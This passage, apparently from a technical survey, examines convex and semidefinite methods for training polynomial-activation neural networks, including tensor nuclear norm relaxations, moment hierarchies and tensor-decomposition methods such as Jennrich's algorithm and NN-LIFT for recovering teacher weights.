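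In practice, increasing β tends to lower the ranks of Z and Z′, which makes the network narrower. On a credit approval dataset with 15 inputs, Bartan and Pilanci got the best test accuracy at β = 10, where the optimal network had about 20 neurons out of a possible 32. On a dataset of radar returns from the ionosphere, with 33 inputs, the best value was β = 1, with about 40 neurons out of a possible 68. But changing β also changes the problem. Training a five-neuron network at a given β would still require m* to be at most five at that β, and m* is known only after solving the SDP.

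### Several outputs and convolutional networks

The same method works for a network with C outputs, such as one per class in classification. The penalty sums the absolute values of all the output weights, and the SDP has a separate pair of matrices for each output. The optimal network needs at most 2(d + 1)C neurons. Each extracted neuron contributes to only one output, so the outputs do not share neurons even when sharing would make the network smaller.

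A convolutional network applies the same small weight vectors, called filters, to many patches of an image. For K patches with f entries each, the SDP has K pairs of matrices with f + 1 rows, and 2(f + 1)K filters are always enough. Averaging the activations over groups of patches reduces the number of matrices, and averaging over the whole image reduces it to one pair, regardless of the image's size.

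### How the method performed in experiments

Bartan and Pilanci ran all their experiments on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Their comparison with stochastic gradient descent used 100 examples from a teacher network of ten quadratic neurons, with β = 10⁻⁶. The gradient method used batches of ten examples and the best learning rate from a search. Each run started from different random weights, and some got stuck in a local minimum.

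A quadratic form in ten variables has 55 coefficients, so 100 noiseless examples determine it. With such a small penalty, ordinary regression would have found nearly the same function. The runs that got stuck therefore show that gradient descent can fail on an easy problem, but they are weak evidence that the SDP is better than simpler convex methods.

A test on real data used the UCI annealing dataset, which has 638 examples, 31 inputs and five classes. With β = 1 and the quadratic approximation of ReLU as the activation, the SDP's optimal network had 172 neurons, well below the upper limit of 320. On this and three other UCI datasets, the SDP matched or exceeded the final accuracy of gradient descent in less time. The reported times understate the SDP's advantage because they exclude the search for a learning rate, which only gradient descent needs. Quadratic regression is again feasible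 on the annealing data, since a quadratic polynomial in 31 variables has 528 coefficients for each class.

Bartan and Pilanci also measured accuracy on 24 two-class UCI datasets with 100 to 583 examples and 3 to 60 inputs. They highlight the best of three SDPs with different activations, but a fairer comparison uses only the SDP with the same activation and type of penalty as the network trained by gradient descent. That SDP was more accurate on 12 datasets, less accurate on 9 and equal on 3. Some differences were large in each direction. The SDP scored 81% against gradient descent's 70% on a set of artificial logic problems, and 78% against 89% on a hepatitis dataset. The theorem guarantees only the lowest value of the training objective, not better predictions on held-out data, which these scores measure.

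Each image experiment used two classes, such as handwritten zeros and ones, and 10,000 to 12,600 images. The networks were convolutional, with small filters and averaging over the whole image, so the SDP needed only one pair of small matrices. The SDP matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of stochastic gradient descent and was faster, although the reported times exclude two minutes of preparation.

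A fully connected network on the same images of handwritten digits would be much harder to train this way. Each image has 784 pixels, so Z and Z′ would each have 785 rows and about 308,500 distinct entries. For the squared error, Bartan and Pilanci first condense the data into a matrix with d² + d + 1 rows, which speeds up training because the computation needed to solve the SDP no longer depends on the number of examples. With 784 inputs, that matrix would have about 379 billion entries.

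## What does lifting give when the activation has degree three or more?

For activations of degree three or more, lifting still turns the training of a wide network into a convex problem, but this convex problem is itself NP-hard in general. Take σ(z) = zᵏ, hidden weight vectors of length 1 and the penalty β(|α₁| + … + |αₘ|), as in the quadratic case. If the network is wide enough, training it means minimising

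loss(⟨T, x₁^⊗k⟩, …, ⟨T, x_N^⊗k⟩) + β‖T‖∗

over all symmetric tensors T with k indices. The nuclear norm ‖T‖∗ is again the smallest total weight |α₁| + |α₂| + … among all ways of writing T as a sum of terms αⱼuⱼ^⊗k with unit vectors uⱼ. Friedland and Lim (2014), in *Nuclear Norm of Higher-Order Tensors*, proved that some decomposition always attains this minimum. They also showed that allowing terms built from k different vectors would not lower it. With ten inputs and a cubic activation, T has 220 coefficients, and a theorem of Carathéodory about convex hulls implies that 220 neurons are always enough.

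### Why the norm is hard to compute

The tensors with nuclear norm at most 1 form a convex set, the convex hull of the tensors ±u^⊗k for unit vectors u. To use this set, an algorithm must determine whether a given tensor belongs to it. For a matrix, it can do this by computing the eigenvalues. Friedland and Lim proved that testing membership is NP-hard for tensors with three indices, even if the algorithm may give either answer for tensors very close to the boundary.

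The same difficulty appears in the dual problem. In the quadratic case, a list v of N numbers gave a lower bound on the training objective if a certain function h stayed between −β and β on the unit sphere. For the activation zᵏ, that function is

h(u) = v₁(x₁ᵀu)ᵏ + … + v_N(x_Nᵀu)ᵏ.

When k = 2, the polynomial's largest and smallest values on the sphere are eigenvalues of a matrix. When k = 4, finding the largest value can require finding the size κ of a graph's largest clique (a set of vertices that are all joined to one another), which is NP-hard for a general graph. Friedland and Lim take a graph with d vertices and add up 2uₛ²uₜ² over all its edges. The maximum of this sum on the unit sphere is (κ − 1)/κ. For a triangle the maximum is 2/3, at u = (1, 1, 1)/√3, and removing one edge lowers it to 1/2.

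A dataset can produce exactly this function, because

12uₛ²uₜ² = (uₛ + uₜ)⁴ + (uₛ − uₜ)⁴ − 2uₛ⁴ − 2uₜ⁴.

The inputs are the standard unit vectors and, for each edge, the sum and difference of the two unit vectors for its endpoints. With squared error, the network that always outputs zero is optimal exactly when v = 2y satisfies the constraint on h. So for a quartic activation, deciding whether the zero network is optimal can be as hard as finding the largest clique, even when the network is wide.

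Many other problems also become hard when the number of indices rises from two to three. Håstad proved in 1990 that computing the rank of a tensor is NP-hard, and Hillar and Lim proved in 2013 that computing eigenvalues, singular values and best rank-one approximations is too. In *Complexity and computation for the spectral norm and nuclear norm*, Hu, Jiang and Li (2023) asked where between matrices and general tensors problems become hard. They proved that the nuclear norm of a tensor with three indices can be computed in polynomial time if one of its dimensions is fixed.

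That result bears on quadratic networks with several outputs. If the outputs share neurons and the penalty on each neuron is the length of its vector of output weights, the lifted object is a d-by-d-by-C tensor, where C is the number of outputs. Its nuclear norm is hard to compute when C can grow, but not when C is fixed. Hu and colleagues approximated such norms with controlled error for tensors with one dimension of up to six and two of 50 or more. Bartan and Pilanci's penalty avoids the tensor by giving each output its own matrices. The tensor for a cubic network has no such small dimension, because all three equal d.

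A cruder approach is to rearrange a d-by-d-by-d tensor into a matrix with d rows and d² columns and use the matrix's nuclear norm. Hu and colleagues report that this approximates the tensor's norm to within a factor of √d, about 3.2 for ten inputs. But most factorisations of the rearranged matrix do not correspond to neurons.

### Relaxing the nuclear norm

Tang and Shah (2015) applied the Lasserre hierarchy to the nuclear norm in *Guaranteed Tensor Decomposition*. For odd k, we can take all output weights to be positive, since −(uᵀx)ᵏ = (−uᵀx)ᵏ. A network is then a collection of positive masses on the unit sphere, with mass αⱼ at the point uⱼ. The entries of T are the collection's degree-k moments, and the penalty is its total mass. The nuclear norm of T is therefore the smallest total mass of any such collection whose degree-k moments are the entries of T.

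This is the kind of problem that moment relaxations handle. For a cubic activation, the relaxation of order 2 has a variable for every moment up to degree 4. It minimises the total mass y₀, subject to three conditions:

- The moments of degree 3 equal the entries of T.
- The moment matrix M₂ is positive semidefinite.
- Multiplying any polynomial of degree at most 2 by ‖u‖² leaves its pseudo-expectation unchanged, as it would for masses on the unit sphere.

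The unknown point u has only d coordinates, however many neurons the network has. With ten inputs, M₂ has 66 rows.

The polynomial x₁²x₂ shows how this works. Two cubic neurons can approximate it as closely as one likes, but only with output weights that grow without limit. The nuclear norm rules out such networks. The cheapest exact network has three neurons, whose weight vectors are 120 degrees apart:

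x₁²x₂ = (4/9)(0.866x₁ + 0.5x₂)³ + (4/9)(−0.866x₁ + 0.5x₂)³ + (1/9)(−x₂)³.

The output weights add up to 1. To prove that no network has a smaller sum of absolute output weights, let q(u) = 3u₁²u₂ − u₂³. At angle θ on the unit circle, q equals sin 3θ, so it lies between −1 and 1. For any cubic network that computes x₁²x₂, the sum α₁q(u₁) + … + αₘq(uₘ) depends only on T and equals 1. Since each |q(uⱼ)| is at most 1, |α₁| + … + |αₘ| is at least 1.

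The relaxation of order 2 finds this proof, because on the circle

1 − q(u) = ½[(2u₂ − 1)(1 + u₂)]² + ½[(2u₂ − 1)u₁]².

Each square contains a polynomial of degree 2, so the certificate is available at order 2 and the relaxation is exact.

Tang and Shah proved that order 2 is exact for every cubic tensor whose weight vectors are nearly orthogonal. If the columns of X are the weight vectors, XᵀX must differ from the identity matrix by at most 0.0016 in spectral norm. This strict condition allows at most d vectors, and the angle between any two must be within about a tenth of a degree of 90.

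They did not try to optimise the constant, and their experiments suggest that it is far too cautious. With ten inputs and up to ten neurons, order 2 recovered all the moments up to degree 4 when every inner product was at most 0.45 in absolute value, which allows angles down to about 63 degrees. With a limit of 0.38, it succeeded for up to about 2.1d − 6.4 neurons, or 14 for ten inputs. Each setting had only ten trials. (For random weight vectors, low orders provably suffice even with many more neurons than inputs.)

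### Even degrees and larger tests

*Symmetric Tensor Nuclear Norms* (Nie, 2016) extends the method to even k, where changing the sign of u does not change the neuron's output. The relaxation therefore needs separate collections of masses for positive and negative output weights, much like the matrices Z and Z′ in the quadratic SDP. For the same reason, Nie keeps only the half of the sphere where the entries of u have a non-negative sum.

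The relaxations converge to the true norm as the order grows. They reach it at a finite order if the optimal dual polynomial, the counterpart of q, has an SOS certificate of some degree. Nie's earlier work on finite convergence shows that such a certificate exists if the polynomial curves strictly downwards along the sphere at every point where it reaches its maximum. No fixed order is exact for all tensors unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms.

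In Nie's examples with real tensors, order 2 was always enough. On a laptop, a cubic example with ten inputs took 2.7 seconds and a quartic one took 21.5 seconds. But both are easier than their size suggests. The entry of the cubic tensor at position (a, b, c) is a + b + c, so its polynomial is

3(x₁ + 2x₂ + … + 10x₁₀)(x₁ + … + x₁₀)².

It depends on only two linear functions of the inputs, and so does the quartic polynomial, whose tensor has entries cos(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/e). The optimal networks have three and four neurons. These examples show that the solver can handle matrices of this size, but they give little evidence of how often order 2 is exact for a typical polynomial in ten variables.

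*Low-Rank Tensor Recovery via Theta Nuclear p-Norm* (2025) studies a related hierarchy and notes that its lowest level is exact for matrices, but that it is unclear whether any finite level is exact for tensors.

### Extracting the neurons

If the moment matrix passes the flat truncation test, the standard eigenvalue computation extracts the points uⱼ and their masses, which are the neurons and output weights. At order 2 the test compares M₂ with M₁, which has d + 1 rows, so it can identify at most d + 1 neurons. For ten inputs that limit is 11, although a cubic function determines the weights of up to 21 neurons when those weights are generic. Tang and Shah point out that extracting more than d + 1 neurons requires order 3 or higher, even when order 2 gives the right moments.

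Nie found that the test usually fails in any case. The training problem fixes only the moments of degree k, and the solver may fill in the others in a way that no small collection of points can match. Nie's algorithm discards everything except the total mass and the moments of degree k:

1. Solve the relaxation of order t.
2. Look for any collection of masses on the sphere that has the same total and the same moments of degree k. This is a second moment problem, and a random objective helps to select a solution with few points.
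3. If one exists, its points and masses are an optimal set of neurons, and the relaxation is exact. Otherwise, increase t and start again.

Even an exact solution may not be the teacher network. Suppose the teacher has two cubic neurons with output weights 1 and −1, and the angle between their weight vectors is 10 degrees. The two outputs nearly cancel, and three neurons with weight vectors 120 degrees apart can compute the same function with a total weight of about 0.52, compared with the teacher's 2. In the plane, a pair of neurons with opposite output weights has the smallest total weight of any network computing the same function only if the angle is at least 60 degrees.

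Tang and Shah cite a general limit of this kind. Minimising total weight can recover a set of neurons for all possible output weights only if the angle between any two neurons is at least 2/k radians, or about 38 degrees for a cubic activation. This limit does not matter for fitting, because any optimal network will do.

### From the norm to training

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a network of degree three or more through these relaxations. *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024), a follow-up to Bartan and Pilanci's work, uses a quadratic activation for its polynomial networks. The closest published work is on tensor denoising, where Tang and Shah estimate a tensor close to a noisy one while penalising the relaxed nuclear norm. Their single example had five inputs, six terms and noise with a standard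 deviation of half the average size of the entries. The order-2 relaxation removed much of the noise.

Going from denoising to training takes one small step. Denoising observes each entry of T with noise, whereas a training example observes ⟨T, xᵢ^⊗k⟩, which is a linear combination of the entries. For a cubic activation, one can therefore minimise

loss(⟨T, x₁^⊗3⟩, …, ⟨T, x_N^⊗3⟩) + βy₀,

where the entries of T are now variables and y₀ and T satisfy the conditions of the order-2 relaxation. With the squared error, this is an SDP. Its optimum is a lower bound on the training objective of every cubic network, however wide. If Nie's procedure then finds neurons with total weight y₀, they form a globally optimal network.

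This inference can certify that the relaxation is exact for some datasets, but only after one solves the relaxed problem. By Tang and Shah's theorem, order 2 is exact if the T that solves the relaxed problem comes from nearly orthogonal weight vectors. Nearly orthogonal weight vectors in the best network are not enough, because the relaxed objective may be lower at some other T. If the relaxation is inexact, T still defines a polynomial that one can use for prediction. In that case the penalty acts as a regulariser for polynomial regression, and the neurons remain unknown.

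### Relaxing the weights directly

The Lasserre hierarchy also applies to the original training problem, with every weight as a variable. It needs no special penalty and, unlike the nuclear norm, can keep the number of neurons fixed, but the relaxation is large. A network with ten inputs and ten neurons has 110 weights. The squared loss has degree 2(k + 1) in these weights, so the smallest usable order is k + 1. The table compares the number of rows in the moment matrix at that order with the number in the smallest lifted problem for a wide network.

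| Degree k | Smallest order for the weights | Rows, weights as variables | Rows, wide network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 234,136 | 11 (two matrices, exact) |
| 3 | 4 | 6,672,876 | 66 |
| 4 | 5 | 153,476,148 | 66 (two matrices) |
| 5 | 6 | 2,967,205,528 | 286 |

For the quadratic activation, storing the moment matrix in full would take about 440 gigabytes, and the SDP would have almost three billion moments as variables. Bartan and Pilanci's two matrices have 132 distinct entries in total. Order 3 is the lowest order at which the hierarchy can express the loss, and the relaxation is not guaranteed to be exact at that order.

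Removing the freedom to rescale makes the hierarchy's problem smaller. In a quadratic network, one can absorb the size of each output weight into the hidden weights and keep only its sign. For each possible number of positive signs, from 0 to 10, the result is a problem with 100 variables and a loss of degree 4. Order 2 is enough to express it, with a moment matrix of 5,151 rows. The reduction is large, but each of the 11 SDPs still has about 4.6 million moments.

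Balada Gaggioli, Henrion and Korda (2026), in *Composition and tensor train structure in polynomial optimization*, show that some much larger problems are tractable if a chain of small steps computes the polynomial. They introduce a variable for each intermediate result, so that every step involves only a few variables, and obtain certified bounds for problems with up to a thousand variables. In their neural network application, the weights are fixed and the unknown is the input. This approach helps less when the weights are the unknowns. One could process the neurons one by one, but each step would have to carry forward the running output for all N examples, or something equivalent such as the coefficients of T.

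### Interchangeable neurons

It is also hard to extract the weights from a relaxation that treats every weight as a variable. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to number ten different neurons, so the problem has at least that many minimisers. Interior-point solvers tend to return an average over all of them, which erases the differences between the neurons.

A network with two cubic neurons, output weights of 1 and weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) computes x₁³ + x₂³. Swapping the neurons gives the only other minimiser of this form. In a solution spread evenly over these two minimisers, each neuron's average weight vector is (½, ½). A network with these average weights computes (x₁ + x₂)³/4 instead.

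Flat truncation would separate the minimisers, but only at an order high enough for the rank of the moment matrices to reach the number of minimisers. Ten cubic neurons with the output weights absorbed have 100 variables. If a ball constraint bounds the weights, the test compares the ranks of Mₜ and Mₜ₋₁, and for a solution spread over all 10! minimisers both ranks must be at least 3,628,800. M₃ has only 176,851 rows, so t − 1 must be at least 4. The relaxation therefore needs order 5 or higher, and its moment matrix has at least 96,560,646 rows.

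The problem is worse for quadratic neurons. Changing the sign of any weight vector leaves the function unchanged, so averaging over these equivalent solutions makes every weight vector zero. The weight vectors can also vary continuously without changing the function, because a matrix has many decompositions, so no finite rank is large enough for a solution that spreads over the whole family.

When the neurons are unique up to order, requiring the first entries of the weight vectors to be in decreasing order typically leaves one numbering and adds nine constraints. Adding a small random term to the objective has a similar effect, but neither method makes the moment matrix smaller.

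The relaxation of the nuclear norm avoids the difficulty because its masses lie on the sphere of weight vectors for a single neuron. Ten neurons are ten points on that sphere, and their order does not matter, so flat truncation has to identify ten points instead of 3,628,800.

### Learning the activation instead of the weights

Most published uses of the hierarchy on neural networks fix the weights, which sharply reduces the number of variables. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (2020) uses the hierarchy to bound how quickly a trained network's output can change with its input. *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* (2026) places an SOS certificate inside the training loop and differentiates through the SDP. The SDP finds the best certificate for the current network, but gradient-based training still determines the weights.

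Zhang, Nie and Tang (2025), in *Learning Polynomial Activation Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, use the hierarchy to choose parameters of the network itself. Only the coefficients of the activation polynomials are unknown, and all the neurons in a layer share the same activation. The weight matrices are given in advance, although the paper describes the method as a departure from training by gradient descent.

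Their first experiment uses networks with two hidden layers and quadratic activations. Setting one constant term to 1 removes a freedom to rescale and leaves five coefficients. A sixth variable, θ, bounds the loss. With six variables, the moment matrix at order 3 has 84 rows, whatever the width of the layers. The networks have between 1,200 and 4,800 fixed weights.

In each experiment the inputs, weights and true coefficients were random, and the labels contained noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The layers had 20 to 40 neurons, with the same number of inputs and outputs, and there were 50 to 250 examples. Order 3 solved every instance. The table gives the ranges over five network sizes. The error is the Euclidean distance between the true and learned coefficients. The paper gives no unit for the times, which are presumably in seconds on a laptop.

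| Activations, by hidden layer | Variables | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, quadratic | 6 | 0.0012–0.0019 | 5.3–7.9 |
| Quadratic, cubic | 7 | 0.0012–0.0065 | 17.3–26.4 |
| Linear, linear, linear | 5 | 0.0006–0.0016 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Quadratic, linear, linear | 6 | 0.0007–0.0055 | 2.9–4.3 |

The times barely depend on the width of the network, but one extra coefficient roughly triples them.

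Zhang and colleagues use an unusual loss in these experiments. They average the signed errors over all the examples for each output, and the loss is the largest of these averages in absolute value. Errors of opposite sign can cancel, so a network that is 5 too high on one example and 5 too low on another has a loss of zero on that pair. The averaging also reduces the whole dataset to one equation for each output, so adding examples reduces the noise but doesn't add equations.

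The method recovers the coefficients here because the networks have 20 to 40 outputs and at most six unknown coefficients. A single output would give one equation for five or six unknowns, and many wrong activations could reach a loss of zero. Zhang and colleagues remark that a minimum of zero means exact recovery, but this holds only if the averaged equations have a unique solution. The more usual sum of squared errors would not let errors cancel in the average. It would double the degree of the polynomial, raising the smallest usable order from 2 to 3 in the first experiment, which would still be feasible with five unknowns.

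A separate test measured prediction error on new data for networks with a cubic and a quadratic activation. The mean squared error, summed over the outputs, was between 0.0026 and 0.0133. Label noise alone would contribute about 0.002 to 0.004. So in these experiments the learned activations fit individual examples well, even though the training loss did not require it.

One small example in the paper shows that finding activation coefficients can be much easier than training weights. It has two data points, four outputs and four unknown coefficients, with a quadratic activation followed by a linear one. The order-1 relaxation fails the flat truncation test, while order 2 passes it and finds the exact coefficients. But this example can be solved without the hierarchy, because the four equations are linear in the last layer's two coefficients and in the products of its slope with the first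 layer's two coefficients. Ordinary elimination gives these four numbers, and dividing the two products by the slope gives the first layer's coefficients.

Zhang and colleagues show experimentally that the hierarchy can find and certify a global optimum over a handful of parameters inside a network with thousands of fixed weights. They do not compare their method with gradient descent or any other solver. They suggest using gradient descent for most of the training and the hierarchy to optimise the activation of a single layer, but they have not tested this.

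## How can tensor decomposition recover weights from data?

The relaxations described so far search for weights that fit a given dataset. Recovering a teacher network's weights is a different task, and most algorithms for it assume the inputs are drawn at random from a known probability density. Certain averages over the data are then tensors built from the teacher's weight vectors, and decomposing such a tensor recovers the weights.

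Under these assumptions, weights are easier to recover for cubic networks than for quadratic ones, the reverse of the order for fitting. No algorithm can recover the weights of a quadratic network with a single output, but polynomial-time algorithms can recover those of a cubic network if its weight vectors are linearly independent.

### Averages that contain the weights

Start with one input x drawn from the standard Gaussian density p, whose derivative is p′(x) = −x·p(x). For a smooth function f that does not grow too quickly, integration by parts gives

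∫ x f(x) p(x) dx = −∫ f(x) p′(x) dx = ∫ f′(x) p(x) dx.

So the average of x·f(x) equals the average of f′(x), a result known as Stein's lemma. We can estimate the left side from inputs and labels alone, which gives us the average slope of f even though f is unknown.

For other densities, −p′(x)/p(x) replaces x, and repeated integration by parts handles higher derivatives. With d inputs, the third-order score function S₃(x) is minus the tensor of third derivatives of the density, divided by the density. The sign is minus for odd orders and plus for even ones. The generalised lemma states that the average of y·S₃(x) equals the average of the tensor of third derivatives of f, and likewise for other orders. Borsoi and colleagues explain that knowing the input density substitutes for being able to differentiate the unknown function.

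For standard Gaussian inputs, the entries of S₃ are polynomials such as x₁³ − 3x₁ at position (1,1,1), x₁²x₂ − x₂ at (1,1,2), and x₁x₂x₃ at (1,2,3).

Now let f be a network. Differentiating the neuron αⱼσ(uⱼᵀx + bⱼ) brings out a factor of uⱼ each time, so the average of y·S₃(x) is

λ₁u₁^⊗3 + … + λₘuₘ^⊗3,

where λⱼ is αⱼ times the average of σ‴(uⱼᵀx + bⱼ). For σ(z) = z³ the third derivative is always 6, and the average is six times the network's tensor T. For σ(z) = z² it is zero. The second-order average still gives 2(α₁u₁u₁ᵀ + … + αₘuₘuₘᵀ), but many different sets of weights share that matrix.

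For a cubic activation, ordinary regression is a better way to find T than averaging y·S₃(x), because the average has sampling error even when the labels have no noise. With one input and labels y = x³, regression can determine the coefficient from a single example with x ≠ 0. In the same case, y(x³ − 3x) has mean 6 and standard deviation 75, so estimating the mean with a standard error of 1% takes about 1.6 million examples. Score functions are useful because they also work for activations that have no finite list of coefficients to fit, such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

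### Jennrich's algorithm

The oldest algorithm for decomposing the tensor compares two of its slices. Harshman published it in 1970 and credited it to Robert Jennrich. Suppose the teacher computes

(x₁ + x₂)³ + (x₁ + 2x₂)³ = 2x₁³ + 9x₁²x₂ + 15x₁x₂² + 9x₂³.

The two slices of its tensor are

```
A = [ 2  3 ]      B = [ 3  5 ]
    [ 3  5 ]          [ 5  9 ]
```

Both are combinations of the same two matrices, u₁u₁ᵀ and u₂u₂ᵀ, with u₁ = (1, 1) and u₂ = (1, 2). In A the coefficients are the first entries of the weight vectors, 1 and 1. In B they are the second entries, 1 and 2. If X is the matrix with columns u₁ and u₂ and D is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, then A = XXᵀ and B = XDXᵀ. Therefore BA⁻¹ = XDX⁻¹, and the eigenvectors of this product are the weight vectors. Here

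```
BA⁻¹ = [  0  1 ]
       [ −2  3 ]
```

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, with eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, 2). Linear equations then give the output weights.

The general algorithm replaces A and B with two random combinations of the slices, which makes the eigenvalues distinct. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (Janzamin, Ge and colleagues, 2019) shows that this algorithm finds the decomposition of an exact tensor with probability one if the weight vectors are linearly independent. It also notes that a straightforward implementation is not very robust to noise. In the example, changing the 5 to 5.1 in both slices, a 2% error in one coefficient, moves the eigenvectors to about (1, 0.46) and (1, 1.79). This turns the first weight vector by 20 degrees. The two weight vectors are only 18 degrees apart, so A is close to singular and its inverse magnifies the error.

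### NN-LIFT

Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar (2015), in *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity*, built a complete training method on the score-function identity. They call it NN-LIFT, for "Neural Network LearnIng using Feature Tensors". It has five steps:

1. Average yᵢS₃(xᵢ) over the examples to estimate the third-order tensor.
2. Whiten the tensor, which makes its components perpendicular.
3. Find the components by power iteration and undo the whitening to get the weight vectors.
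4. Estimate the biases from a Fourier transform.
5. Fit the output weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on the squared weights.

Whitening requires a matrix with the same components as the tensor, such as A = u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ in the example above. We choose W so that WᵀAW is the identity. The transformed vectors Wᵀu₁ and Wᵀu₂ have outer products that add up to the identity, which is possible only if they are perpendicular and have length 1. One choice of W sends (1, 1) to (0.707, −0.707) and (1, 2) to (0.707, 0.707), so the angle between them grows from 18 to 90 degrees.

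NN-LIFT normally computes this matrix from the second-order average of y·S₂(x). For cubic neurons without biases, that average is zero because the second derivative, 6uᵀx, has mean zero, so NN-LIFT uses a random combination of the tensor's slices instead. Janzamin and colleagues require the matrix's coefficients to be non-zero, but their derivation also needs them all to have the same sign because it takes their square roots. A teacher with both positive and negative output weights can violate this second condition. Jennrich's algorithm does not require the coefficients to have the same sign.

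Power iteration starts from a vector z. It multiplies the tensor by z along two of its three indices, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Suppose the whitened tensor is v₁^⊗3 + v₂^⊗3 with v₁ and v₂ perpendicular, and z = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂. Each step squares both coefficients before rescaling, so a ratio of 2 to 1 becomes 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 256 to 1. After a few steps, z is close to v₁. Subtracting v₁^⊗3 from the tensor lets the same procedure find v₂. Power iteration on the matrix v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ would leave the ratio unchanged.

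For Gaussian inputs the method never has to store the tensor. Before whitening, a step from a vector z of length 1 amounts to averaging

y[(zᵀx)²x − 2(zᵀx)z − x]

over the examples, which takes about Nd operations.

The tensor does not determine the sign of each weight vector, since flipping the signs of both uⱼ and λⱼ leaves the tensor unchanged. Janzamin and colleagues therefore assume that σ(z) = 1 − σ(−z), as is true of a sigmoid. Regression can then compensate for a wrong sign by flipping the sign of the output weight and adjusting the constant term.

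The Fourier step relies on a neuron's output varying only along its weight vector. The bias shifts the neuron's graph in that direction, which changes only the phase of its Fourier transform. NN-LIFT estimates the transform at random frequencies close to the direction of uⱼ and reads the bias from the phase. The estimate divides each label by the density at its input, so rare inputs have a very large influence. Cubic activations do not need this step. For inputs with mean zero, the second derivative of (uᵀx + b)³ averages 6b·uuᵀ. Once the weight vectors are known, solving linear equations in the second-order average gives the products αⱼbⱼ.

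### How many examples it needs

The main result of Janzamin and colleagues is that NN-LIFT learns the teacher's function with mean squared error of order ε² from a polynomial number of examples. For standard Gaussian inputs, the leading term in that number is

(m·d³/ε²) · s_max²/s_min⁶,

where s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest singular values of the matrix whose columns are the weight vectors. Logarithmic factors and a polynomial in several other quantities multiply it. Those quantities include the inverse of the smallest λⱼ, the spread of the output weights and the inverse of a lower limit on the density.

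With ten inputs, ten perpendicular weight vectors of length 1 and ε = 0.1, the leading term is one million. An earlier analysis by Barron gives md/ε², which is 10,000 here, but for a method that is not computationally efficient. The singular values can matter far more than d. For two unit vectors 18 degrees apart, like those in the example, s_max²/s_min⁶ is about 14,000. Whitening makes the vectors perpendicular but also magnifies the sampling error.

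A second theorem covers targets that are not networks, with an extra error term that depends on how well m neurons can approximate the target. It applies only to very smooth targets, whose Fourier transforms have little weight at high frequencies. For Gaussian inputs, the leading factor in this condition makes it stricter in proportion to d^1.5. The condition also becomes stricter as neurons are added, because more components are harder to separate, even though a wider network can approximate more functions.

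### When the assumptions fail

Whitening cannot make the weight vectors perpendicular if they are linearly dependent. They are always dependent when m is greater than d, and they are also dependent in narrower networks if one weight vector is a linear combination of the others. Whitening still works when the vectors are almost dependent, but they make s_min small, which increases the number of examples needed.

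With symmetric inputs and no biases, the third-order average vanishes for any even activation, not just the square, because the activation's third derivative is odd and averages to zero. It also vanishes for ReLU, because max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2 is a linear function plus an even one. A method for such networks has to use the fourth-order average, which is noisier.

The requirement of a known, smooth density is the hardest to meet. It rules out discrete inputs, which is unsurprising because learning networks on bit strings includes learning parities from noisy labels, a problem with no known fast algorithm. With continuous inputs, using the wrong density can create neurons that do not exist. Suppose the teacher is the linear function y = x₁, whose third derivatives are zero. If x₁ follows a Laplace distribution with variance 1, its fourth moment is 6, so the Gaussian formula gives E[x₁(x₁³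 − 3x₁)] = 6 − 3 = 3 at position (1,1,1). This error is half of what a true neuron x₁³ contributes under Gaussian inputs, and collecting more data does not remove it.

One can try to estimate the score function from unlabeled inputs. Janzamin and colleagues point to several methods, including denoising autoencoders, which approximately learn the first-order score. The third-order score involves two further derivatives, and differentiating an estimate magnifies its errors.

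Gao, Makkuva and colleagues (2018) quantified this difficulty in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks under General Input Distributions*. They fit a polynomial to the logarithm of the density around each point and compute the score from its coefficients. With ten-dimensional inputs and polynomials of degree three, their guaranteed error for the third-order score shrinks like N^(−1/18) in the number of samples N, so halving it takes about 262,000 times as many samples. Smoother densities allow polynomials of higher degree and a better rate, but the denominator of the exponent still grows with the input dimension d. A classical result of Stone shows that this rate is the best possible for individual derivatives.

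Their experiments on estimation used only two-dimensional inputs. To save computation, they used polynomials of degree two, although their theorem requires at least degree four for the fourth-order score. For a mixture of two Gaussians, the error in this score fell like N^(−0.13), so halving it took about 170 times as many inputs. For a single Gaussian, the rate was about N^(−0.5), but that case suits the estimator unusually well because the logarithm of a Gaussian density is exactly quadratic.

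### Choosing the inputs

The density is known when the experimenter chooses it, and Janzamin and colleagues give polls and drug trials as examples. Someone who can choose each input individually may not need a density at all. The matrix of second derivatives of a cubic network at a point x is

6[α₁(u₁ᵀx)u₁u₁ᵀ + … + αₘ(uₘᵀx)uₘuₘᵀ],

which is six times a combination of the slices of T. For the two-neuron teacher above, this matrix is 6A at the point (1, 0) and 6B at (0, 1). Finite differences compute second derivatives of a cubic exactly, so a few noiseless queries near two points supply everything that Jennrich's algorithm needs.

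Borsoi and colleagues describe a version for networks with several outputs and an unknown activation. It computes the matrix of first derivatives at N points and stacks these matrices into a tensor. Its components contain the weights of both layers and the values of σ′ at those points, from which one can fit the activation. This tensor is not symmetric, and decomposing such tensors is NP-hard in general, although local search often works well. With a second hidden layer, the derivatives no longer form a sum with one rank-one term per neuron, and only a few methods have been extended to that case.

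### Losses that perform the decomposition

Gradient descent on the usual squared error is also a kind of tensor decomposition. Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, proved this for Gaussian inputs and weight vectors of length 1. They write the activation as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another under the Gaussian density. If σ̂ᵣ is the coefficient of the normalised polynomial of degree r, and stars mark the teacher's weights, the average squared error is a constant plus the sum over r of

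σ̂ᵣ² · ‖(α₁\*u₁\*^⊗r + … + αₘ\*uₘ\*^⊗r) − (α₁u₁^⊗r + … + αₘuₘ^⊗r)‖².

For σ(z) = z³, only two terms remain: six times the squared error in the third-order tensor, plus nine times the squared error in the weighted sum of the weight vectors. For ReLU, infinitely many terms remain.

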